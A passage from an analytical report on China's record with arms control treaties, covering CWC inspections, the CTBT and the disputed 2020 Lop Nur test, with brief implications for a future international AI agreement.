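The duties concerning other countries were more demanding. In the 1980s, China supported Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and did things that would clearly have violated the NPT had it been a member, according to The National Interest. This complicates the claim that China gave up nothing by joining. Membership replaced promises that China could reinterpret or withdraw with a legal obligation. That obligation would not burden a government that meant to keep its promises anyway, and would only slightly burden one that meant to break the treaty as freely as it had broken its promises. We need to know what China exported after 1992 to tell which kind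 of government it was.

Even an honest member had a good deal of room to interpret the NPT. Medeiros points out that the treaty does not specify what export controls a member must adopt or which goods they should cover, and that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The United States wanted China to end all nuclear trade with Iran, for example, while China replied that the treaty allowed civilian trade under safeguards. Similar disputes are likely under any AI agreement that bans "assistance" or "misuse" without defining those terms.

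### Conventional weapons

China belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and all five of its protocols. The protocols ban weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, restrict mines and incendiary weapons, ban blinding lasers, and deal with unexploded munitions left after a war. Diplomats also discuss autonomous weapons under the convention, which has no inspectors.

China's choices about landmines are revealing because it could accept limits on them, a ban, or both. It accepted an amended protocol that limits which mines an army may use and how, but lets the army keep them. It has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines or the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area.

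In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office says that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against countries' "legitimate security needs", but does not mention either ban. It says much more about China's work clearing mines. Since 1998, China has given training, equipment or other help to more than 40 countries, and its peacekeepers have removed more than 21,600 mines and other unexploded weapons. This work has humanitarian value, but it does not require the Chinese army to give up anything.

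The United States and Russia are also outside both bans, so China's absence attracts little attention. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons either, but China's refusal is more awkward because Beijing has called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons since 1964 and many developing countries support the treaty. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* points out that Beijing did not comment on the treaty in the white paper.

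China acceded to the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020. The treaty covers international transfers of conventional weapons, from small arms to tanks and warships. Members must refuse transfers that would break a UN arms embargo, and transfers of weapons they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. They must assess the risk of serious abuses before approving other exports, and report on their trade every year.

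Joining the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 was diplomatically attractive because China could present itself as a supporter of international rules that Washington was abandoning. President Trump had announced in April 2019 that the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, would withdraw its support.

Joining the Arms Trade Treaty placed only a modest legal burden on China, because each government assesses its own exports and nobody inspects its decisions. This matters because China's three existing export principles do not fit the treaty particularly well. According to the State Council Information Office, exports should serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence, should not undermine peace and stability, and should not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. An official who takes the third principle seriously may be reluctant to ask whether a government will turn the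 weapons on its own citizens, but the treaty requires exporters to consider that kind of risk. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre says that the spread of Chinese-made weapons in African conflicts could undermine Beijing's claims about its conduct.

In October 2023 China ratified the UN Firearms Protocol, which targets the illegal manufacture and trafficking of guns. China already tightly restricts private gun ownership, so it gave up very little by agreeing to act against smugglers.

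### The missing reports to the UN Register

The UN asks governments to report their imports and exports of major weapons each year to its Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly set up the register in December 1991, and the first reports covered 1992. Reporting is voluntary, and the UN publishes what governments submit.

China had doubts about the Register before it existed. At the August 1991 meeting where Li announced the NPT decision, Japan asked China to co-sponsor the proposal. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive record, the Chinese side replied that large countries might use such a system to control smaller ones. It also raised the problem that countries selling weapons to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China, would have to report those sales.

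China took part anyway and reported every year until it withheld its figures for 1997 and 1998. Gill and Medeiros explain in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that it was protesting American reports of weapons exports to Taiwan. Beijing believed the Register should not list Taiwan, which it considered neither a UN member nor a sovereign country. China later resumed reporting, and in the 2025 white paper its government describes its reporting as routine.

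None of the four readings fully explains this episode. China was probably not hiding anything new, because the reports would have contained the kinds of figures it had already published for several years. The weaker-party reading does not fit either, because sales figures reveal almost nothing about where China keeps its missiles. The cost reading fits only if we count Taiwan's status as a cost, and that cost depended on what the United States wrote in its own report. The protest looks sincere because Chinese officials had raised the same objection in 1991, when they had no missing reports to excuse.

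An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem over Taiwan. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so any system for reporting chip production or sales would have to list them in a way Beijing could accept.

Gill and Medeiros found that the reports China did submit left out some Chinese transfers that appeared in other countries' reports or in published sources. China also did not support proposals to widen the Register's scope.

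### Does cost predict what China joins?

The cost estimates below are rough. They rest on each treaty's terms and on who else has joined, not on what China decided.

| Agreement | What China would have to give up | Cost of staying outside | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Help for other countries' weapons programmes | Low in 1968, high by 1991 | Joined in 1992 |
| Protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zones | Threats that it had already promised not to make | Moderate, since many developing countries care about them | Joined four sets |
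| Rules on landmine use | Some types of mine and some ways of using them | Moderate | Joined |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | A whole class of weapon | Low, since the United States and Russia are also outside | Stayed outside |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Some sales, by its own assessment | Low, but joining brought a diplomatic advantage | Joined in 2020 |
| Ban on nuclear weapons | Its entire nuclear arsenal | Low, since no nuclear-armed state belongs | Stayed outside |

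The military sacrifice a treaty requires predicts fairly well whether China joins it. This also accounts for much of the official list of treaties China has joined, since half of the 26 entries in the 2025 white paper require little or no such sacrifice. Seven are the treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica and the protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zones. Gill and Medeiros wrote that these did not genuinely limit China's nuclear arsenal or how it deployed its weapons. Another four deal with nuclear accidents, theft and terrorism, and two are the IAEA agreements on safeguards in China.

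The idea that China joins treaties when joining would harm its interests less than refusing fits the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty less well. Gill and Medeiros describe them as the first two multilateral agreements in which China accepted verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities. China signed the test ban despite deep reservations among its military scientists, so this explanation needs separate evidence that international pressure made refusing even more harmful to China's interests.

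How much China gives up by joining a treaty also doesn't show whether it complies afterwards. The UN publishes the reports that countries submit to its Register, so anyone could see that China had missed two. Outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether a Chinese official who approved an arms sale under the Arms Trade Treaty assessed the risks honestly, or at all.

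## China under inspection: the Chemical Weapons Convention

OPCW inspectors have been visiting Chinese chemical plants since soon after the CWC took effect in 1997, whereas outsiders cannot observe Chinese officials approving arms sales. These inspections are the best evidence that China will let foreigners check what its industry does. China's legislature approved the treaty in 1996, but China did not complete ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. This timing suggests that China was waiting to see whether the United States would be bound too.

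China declared in 1997 that it had run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had since dismantled it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. It was one of 14 states that together declared 97 former production facilities, and the OPCW has certified that all of them were destroyed or converted to peaceful use. The Association adds that more than 500 inspections have verified the dismantling, but this overstates what the inspections did, because most of those in China have been at ordinary chemical plants that never made weapons.

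### How the inspections work

The convention bans all toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless the owner has a permitted purpose for them and holds suitable types and quantities. This covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it gives inspectors no list to work from. The treaty therefore also sorts known chemicals into three "schedules", according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) gave these worldwide figures:

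| Type of site | What it handles | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents with almost no civilian use, such as sarin | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited civilian use, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 374 | 10 |
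| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals, above set amounts | 4,441 | 137 |

Every year each government declares what its plants did in the past year and, for scheduled chemicals, what it expects them to do in the next. The OPCW then decides which plants to inspect, weighing the risks for Schedule 2 sites and choosing Schedule 3 sites and other plants largely at random. The host gets at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection and five days' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 3 site or other plant.

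Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records and equipment with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples but did so in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

To protect trade secrets, the convention provides for "managed access". The host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals are present, so that the analysis doesn't reveal a secret recipe. It may also let inspectors into only some rooms, which they pick at random. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

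These rules also limit how much the inspectors can find. At the 2024 rate, an "other plant" has about a 3% chance of being inspected in a given year, and roughly a 27% chance of at least one inspection over ten years.

### Checking China's count

China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to the 2025 white paper. China's State Council Information Office says no other party to the convention has received more inspections or has more declared industrial facilities. The industrial figure is supported by the yearbook of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, which records the 500th industry inspection in China in 2024. The foreign ministry's page on *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives a total of 710 inspections by March 2025.

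The ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 621 inspections by April 2023. Of these, 475 fell under the article that covers industry and laboratories, and 146 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops had abandoned in China. Almost a quarter of the inspections therefore mainly checked whether Japan was keeping its obligations.

The two breakdowns do not quite match. Inspections outside civilian industry would have risen by 47 between April 2023 and the end of 2024, but the OPCW counted only 13 inspections of abandoned weapons in China in the whole of 2024. The most likely explanation is that the white paper's civilian figure leaves out visits to a military laboratory that the earlier figure included. The convention lets a state make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, and China has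 a facility for this at the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of its Academy of Military Sciences. The OPCW made a technical visit there in 2019. Foreign inspectors have therefore entered at least one Chinese military site, although China had declared it.

China receives many inspections because it has many plants, but rather few for the size of its industry. In 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough to be open to inspection. That was about 28% of the world total. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 84 industry and laboratory inspections from the start of 2018 to April 2023. The OPCW carried out 804 worldwide in 2018–2022 alone, so China's share was only about 10%.

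China is probably not responsible for most of this gap. The convention doesn't require any country to accept more than 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 sites and other plants, so a country that has reached the limit can add factories without receiving more of these inspections. The pandemic also reduced the number of inspections. China negotiated a temporary arrangement with the OPCW and received only 15 industry and laboratory inspections in 2022.

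Even if each of the 508 visits had been to a different site, they would have covered just over a third of the sites China listed in 2023. The visits are better evidence that China is willing to host inspectors than that every site complies with the convention.

China also wants to limit the burden of inspections. In a position paper for the treaty's 2023 review conference, it asked that any changes to industrial inspections add no work for companies and respect "geographical balance". Beijing probably means that inspections should be spread more evenly among countries, since it also complains about how often inspectors come, and equal treatment for each plant would bring China more visits.

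The ministry says every inspection has confirmed that China strictly fulfils its obligations. The OPCW's published results for 2024 cover all countries together. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", its term for serious unanswered questions, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 ended with a request for more information in declarations. Trade data were worse, with discrepancies between the two sides' declarations for 567 of 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. This much ordinary error would make a deliberate omission hard to spot.

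China's administration of the treaty offers some support for the learning reading. Seventeen government bodies coordinate the work nationally, a permanent office in the industry ministry manages it daily, and provinces with large chemical industries have offices down to the county level. Many governments have done less. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) listed 68 parties that had not yet reported adopting all the basic laws the treaty requires, and China was not among them. Hundreds of Chinese officials now have jobs that depend on hosting inspectors properly. It is still unclear whether the leadership would accept inspections of something it valued more than pesticide plants.

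### Challenge inspection and the *Yinhe*

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the accused state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then dispute the boundaries of the site and use managed access inside, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request.

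China disliked this arrangement. In the negotiations, which ended in 1992, it wanted stronger protection against abuse and more control for the Council over requests. When it signed in January 1993, it attached a declaration warning that states should not misuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. The declaration has no legal effect on the inspections, because the convention does not allow reservations to its articles. China thus accepted the highest step on the ladder of commitment on terms that it had tried to weaken. (The United States later passed a law that lets its president refuse such an inspection.)

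A few months after signing, China faced the kind of accusation it had worried about. In the summer of 1993 the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients for chemical weapons, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. China denied it, but American ships and aircraft followed the vessel, which waited at sea for about three weeks because it could not dock. China eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship with American experts present and found neither chemical. The United States said that it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and refused to apologise.

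The search is the closest China has come to a challenge inspection, though the convention was not yet in force. It is weak evidence of China's sincerity, because a government that knew the ship was clean had every reason to allow the search, whatever it was doing elsewhere. The case is stronger evidence about the quality of American intelligence, which officials had presented as reliable. It also gave Beijing a good example to use when arguing that accusers should face some penalty for being wrong.

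No state had requested a challenge inspection under the convention by the end of 2024, more than 27 years after it took effect. Members have preferred less confrontational methods, such as technical help from the OPCW or fact-finding missions. We therefore do not know how China, or almost any other member, would respond to a request.

China's conduct over Syria suggests that it would resist investigations that assign blame for violations. In June 2018 it joined 23 other states in voting against a decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It then voted against the organisation's budget for five years running because the budget paid for this work. China argues that the convention does not authorise such a team. This argument fits its long-standing fear of politically motivated investigations, but China could also have made it simply to shield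 Syria.

### Japan's abandoned weapons

China had an unusually strong reason to want the treaty. Japanese troops used chemical weapons in China during the Second World War and buried or dumped many more as they faced defeat. Chinese authorities have since found abandoned weapons at more than 120 places in 18 provinces, regions and cities. By the government's count, these weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. The convention obliges a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to provide the money, technology and experts to destroy them. By joining, China gained a legal claim on Japan and an international body to check Japan's progress.

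Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, the first in 2007. China says Japan has given the work too little attention and too few resources, but has repeatedly agreed to new plans. The two countries had destroyed 65,903 items by the end of March 2023. By the end of 2024, after large detonation chambers came into use at Haerbaling in north-eastern China, they had destroyed 118,620 of about 153,700 declared items. China still publicly urges Japan to finish the job, as foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did in Global Times' *China urges Japan to fully, thoroughly destroy its abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

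Trade was a second reason to join. The convention banned its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from 2000, which would have hurt a country with a large and growing chemical industry. China also had little need for a small chemical arsenal because it had nuclear weapons. The cost reading therefore explains the decision well. Inspections were a real burden, but China would have lost money and its best legal claim on Japan by staying out.

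### American doubts and the limits of routine inspection

The United States once made more serious accusations than it does now. In 2003 it alleged that China had an "advanced" chemical weapons research and development programme. If so, China's 1997 declaration of a small, dismantled programme was badly incomplete.

More recent American doubts concern China's research. In its April 2024 report, the U.S. State Department said it could not certify that China was meeting its obligations. It pointed to scientists at a military institute who had expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and to military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The finding was milder than those for Russia, Iran, Syria and Burma, which the department certified as breaking the treaty. The Washington Times (2025) reported a year later that, according to the department, China "appears to be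 violating" the convention through this research. The newspaper's paraphrase is stronger than the department's 2024 wording, and interest in a drug's military uses does not show that China has made a weapon.

China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. But in 2021 it had opposed an OPCW decision that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. With Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention lets each state choose its policing methods, provided that the types and quantities of chemicals suit the purpose. Defending a right that China says it does not exercise is a legitimate legal position, but it does nothing to ease suspicion about the research.

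Routine inspections cannot settle the matter because inspectors visit declared sites and look mainly for scheduled chemicals, which do not include fentanyl or most toxins. A military institute could study these substances without appearing on the list from which the OPCW picks sites to inspect.

Syria's case shows how much a declaration can omit. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, the OPCW formed a special team to examine its initial declaration, which Syria amended 20 times. The additions included a production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six previously undeclared warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised were still unresolved. Random visits to the plants on Syria's original list would have been very unlikely to uncover any of this.

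There is no comparable evidence of hidden weapons in China. Its inspection record counts against the strongest version of the bad-faith reading, that China would routinely obstruct foreign inspectors. But a government hiding a small programme in a military laboratory could have hosted the same 508 visits to civilian plants. The United States could request a challenge inspection of the institutes it suspects, but the State Department says it prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases. The department raised its concerns with Chinese officials twice in November 2023 and did not certify China's compliance in April 2024.

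## The test ban: signed, monitored, not ratified

The United States could demand a challenge inspection over its doubts about Chinese chemical research, but not over its far more specific accusation that China set off a concealed nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. The CTBT allows inspections only once it is in force, and China is among the countries whose failure to ratify is preventing that.

### What China wanted from the talks

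The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the test ban in January 1994. China kept testing while it negotiated, with two explosions in each year of the talks. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, China used its 1990s tests to develop warheads for new missiles, so it benefited from delays in the talks.

China asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had once proposed for jobs such as digging canals. Other delegations objected that the same explosions could yield useful weapons data. China dropped the demand in June 1996. In exchange, members may consider allowing peaceful explosions ten years after the treaty takes effect, but only by consensus, so any member can block them.

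The talks over on-site inspections were harder. Washington wanted to cite data from its own satellites and seismometers when requesting an inspection. China wanted only data from the international monitoring network to count, because few countries have good intelligence services and those that do could use them selectively. China largely lost this argument. A member may cite technical information that it has gathered itself, as long as it did so in line with international law. When China signed, it attached a statement opposing the abuse of verification, including through espionage.

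China did better on the vote needed to approve an inspection. It asked for a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, and the final text requires 30 votes. An accused state therefore escapes inspection if 22 members vote no or abstain, whereas under the CWC it escapes only if a large majority votes against the inspection. China still accepted a treaty under which other countries could send inspectors to its test site without its consent.

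China's last known nuclear test took place on 29 July 1996 and had a yield of about 10,000 tonnes of TNT. Within hours Beijing announced that it had finished testing, according to IRIS, an American consortium of seismology institutes. China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

Signing the test ban is better evidence of China's restraint than joining most of the treaties on its official list, because China gave up tests that its weapons scientists wanted. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German government-funded research institute SWP, points out that China had conducted few tests and measured them with cruder instruments than the United States used. But China stopped testing only after completing its planned series, and it has never ratified the treaty.

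### Thirty years without ratification

China's State Council Information Office says that China supports the treaty's early entry into force and has "promoted domestic preparatory work" for it, but does not explain why this work is still unfinished.

The usual explanation for why China has not ratified is that it is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that experts had long expected other holdouts to follow if Washington ratified. China ratified the CWC on the same day as the United States, which fits this pattern. In April 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, thought it "quite unlikely" that Washington, Moscow or Beijing would act alone, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

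China may also want to keep the option of testing. The San Juan Daily Star's *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests* describes deep new shafts at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang, and quotes officials who thought Xi might be preparing to act quickly if another country tested first. China's foreign ministry dismissed such concerns as "clutching at shadows". SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites, so the shafts show that China is preparing for the ban to collapse but don't show that it has decided to break it.

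Waiting for the United States to ratify first is a weaker excuse than it may seem. China could ratify now without having to admit inspectors, because eight other countries would still keep the treaty from entering into force. It would mainly lose the ability to make its ratification conditional on America's. Britain and France both ratified in 1998 without waiting for the United States.

### China's part in the monitoring network

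The CTBTO's network combines seismic stations, infrasound stations that detect very low-pitched sound, radionuclide stations that sample the air, and hydroacoustic stations in the oceans. By February 2026, it had certified 307 of the 337 facilities the treaty requires.

The treaty assigns China 11 stations and a laboratory. The CTBTO certified five of the seismic and radionuclide stations from December 2016 onwards, then an infrasound station at Kunming in August 2025. Half of China's 12 facilities are now certified, compared with about 93% of those elsewhere. China has accepted remote monitoring, but slowly, as it had no certified stations until 20 years after it signed the treaty.

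China has also interrupted the data from its monitoring stations. PISM reports that the US State Department complained in its 2020 compliance report that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors. A CTBTO spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that April that data from China's five certified stations had flowed without interruption since August 2019, after a break that began in 2018. By her account, the data were flowing again well before the alleged test. Host countries send their data voluntarily until the treaty takes effect, so China was free to interrupt them.

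The most important recording of that event came from a sensor in Kazakhstan, which China could not have switched off. A monitoring network like this depends less on the suspected country's honesty than inspections of declared sites do, because sensors in neighbouring countries can also detect tests.

### The accusation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the CD that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by "decoupling", or setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. In August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association, the US government had said only that China had "probably" carried out "tests or experiments" related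 to nuclear weapons in 2018.

China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had promised the previous October. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, urged the United States to recommit to the testing moratorium.

The CTBTO's first response seemed to support China. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) said on 6 February that the organization's monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. NPR (2026) reported that the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis had also found no sign of a test in public seismic data.

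On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, DiNanno's colleague, said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

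The same day, a second *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at that time. Floyd said these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned the two events 11 days earlier.

### What the seismic evidence can bear

The June 2020 signals were far below the network's threshold of about 500 tonnes. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) explained to the CD on 23 February that the network can register much smaller events without being able to identify their cause. His first statement therefore does little to clear China.

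NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, produced the best independent analysis but could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found the same signal and noted that the compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction, but some earthquakes produce it too. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the signal was weak and was recorded at one station.

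The weakness of the 2020 signal is a large part of the problem. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's tests between 1990 and 1996. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground more than 100 times as hard as the 2020 event. Seismologists can learn much more from a stronger signal. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site with older recordings and found that they looked more like past earthquakes than past tests.

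The 12-second gap is also inconclusive. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that the cavity around an explosion can collapse afterwards, but that two earthquakes can also occur close together. SWP favours the first explanation. However, a cavity would collapse at the site of the explosion, and the coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart. SWP also places the event beneath the test site, while Osugi puts Floyd's coordinates more than 100 kilometres from it. NORSAR warned that the data could not fix the location precisely, so the coordinates do not support a collapse, but they do not rule one out.

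Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's recordings for signals that matched the waveforms of known past events in the region. This method can reveal signals too weak for the usual methods to detect. The automated search found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich Mean Time, which suggests mining and other industrial work. No analyst had reviewed these results, and Kitov does not identify any of the events as a test. But the results show that small tremors are common in this part of China, so finding one on a particular day is not suspicious in itself.

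Satellite images have done little to settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call their findings inconclusive because the test could have taken place elsewhere on the very large site or left no visible trace.

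### Hiding a test in a cavity

Decoupling makes an explosion look smaller by a factor that depends on the rock and the shape of the cavity. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which the Arms Control Association summarises, gives a record factor of 70 in a salt dome and a range of 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that achieved factors of only 5 to 10. The table divides the size of a 300-tonne test by these factors to show how large it would appear. It then multiplies the State Department's 10-tonne estimate for the 2020 signal, as reported by SWP, by the same factors to show the possible actual size.

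| Where the explosion happens | Reduction factor | A 300-tonne test looks like | A 10-tonne signal would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | About 4 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| Large cavity in other rock | 20 to 40 | 8 to 15 tonnes | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 30 to 60 tonnes | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| No cavity | 1 | 300 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

A decoupled test of several hundred tonnes could therefore have produced the signal. The range is wider than the table shows, because NORSAR put the apparent size at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. A decoupled test in ordinary rock would then have been between 60 and 600 tonnes.

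SWP goes further and treats the arithmetic as evidence of a nuclear test, arguing that 200 to 400 tonnes would be too large for the experiments the treaty allows. But this argument is circular, because that range appears only if we assume that someone hid an explosion in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal corresponds to about 10 tonnes, which conventional explosives could easily produce, or to a small earthquake.

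The sources disagree about the local geology. Rodgers and Bermudez say Lop Nur is built into a salt lake and so suits decoupling. The Arms Control Association says China conducted its past tests there in granite or other rock. Both could be right about different parts of the site, which is roughly as large as Virginia. However, a salt lake on the surface does not guarantee a thick bed of salt underground.

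The geology also affects whether radioactive gas would escape. Kitov notes that gas can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, while a thick layer of salt would seal it in. Osugi writes that, as of March 2026, nobody had announced finding radioactive traces of a 2020 test. The lack of such a finding makes a test in granite slightly less likely, but hardly changes the likelihood of one in salt.

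China would also have needed a suitable cavity. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 300 tonnes would require a radius of about 13 metres, or some 10,000 cubic metres of excavated rock. China could certainly dig a cavity that size, and could have finished well before the first of the CSIS images was taken.

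### What China might have been doing

If the charge is true, it is the best evidence yet for the bad-faith reading, because China would have secretly broken a promise where it had a lot to gain. The Academies' report says that tests below 100 tonnes are useful for safety work and for developing simple low-yield weapons, while larger tests, up to 1,000 tonnes, can help improve designs and prove compact warheads. China would gain more from such data than the United States, which has tested far more often.

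China may have had a more limited motive. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that it may have been checking that a warhead would not explode by accident, or learning how to spot other countries' hidden tests. Or a safety experiment may have gone wrong, as one did in Nevada in 1957, producing an unexpected explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT. But an accident doesn't fit well with the American account, since there is little reason to dig a large cavity for an experiment that should release almost no nuclear energy.

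There is also some disagreement about what the treaty prohibits. The United States considers any self-sustaining chain reaction a breach, and the Arms Control Association says all the negotiators understood the treaty this way. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the text never defines a nuclear explosion. Experiments that stay below the threshold for such a reaction are legal, and China probably conducts them at Lop Nur, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). A seismometer 720 kilometres away could not show whether an experiment had slightly exceeded that threshold.

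On the public evidence, a Chinese test is plausible but unproven. American intelligence may include much more than one seismic recording, but readers cannot check it, and American officials have been wrong before. They were sure but wrong about the cargo of the *Yinhe* in 1993, and according to PISM, the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test in 1997.

SWP concluded in August 2026 that the evidence was still inconclusive, although it thought governments should take the charge seriously. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The results might eventually help analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal.

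### What an inspection could have settled

If the CTBT had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked China to explain the signal, and China would have had 48 hours to reply. The United States could also have requested an on-site inspection, and the Executive Council would have had to decide within four days. If 30 members had voted in favour, inspectors could have reached China within six days of the request. They could have looked for fresh tunnelling, listened for aftershocks and sampled the soil for radioactive gases.

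Even then, success would not have been certain. China's allies might have denied Washington the votes for an inspection. An inspection area can cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and stretch no more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so the two locations Floyd gave would not both fit inside one. Argon-37, one of the gases most useful to inspectors, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so none worth measuring would have remained by the time Washington made its charge in 2026. Inspectors arriving that late would probably have had to find the cavity and drill into it.

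China could be more open even without the treaty. It could publish that afternoon's recordings from its own earthquake-monitoring stations in Xinjiang, which would reveal very little about its weapons. SWP says that Beijing has rejected the charge without offering a convincing alternative explanation. It also reports that China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. Accepting would have exposed nothing in China, though Beijing may have expected Washington to ask for a visit to Lop Nur in return.

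## Pledges without verification: no first use and other promises

On the day of its first nuclear test, China declared in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would never "at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. Observers have no instrument for verifying this promise, though they can use seismometers to check, at least partly, whether China keeps its later promise not to test nuclear weapons.

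### What China promised

China's no-first-use pledge has no exceptions. Taken literally, it would bind China even if it were losing a conventional war or had suffered a chemical attack. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, writes in a Pacific Forum paper (2025) that the United States, Russia, Britain and France all reserve the right to answer large chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. But the pledge restricts only the use of nuclear weapons. China can build as many as it likes, deploy them anywhere and keep them ready to fire without breaking it.

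China's promise to countries without nuclear weapons is broader than its no-first-use pledge. *China's National Statement on Security Assurances* (1995) commits China not to use nuclear weapons against them or threaten to do so, while its sentence on no first use does not mention threats.

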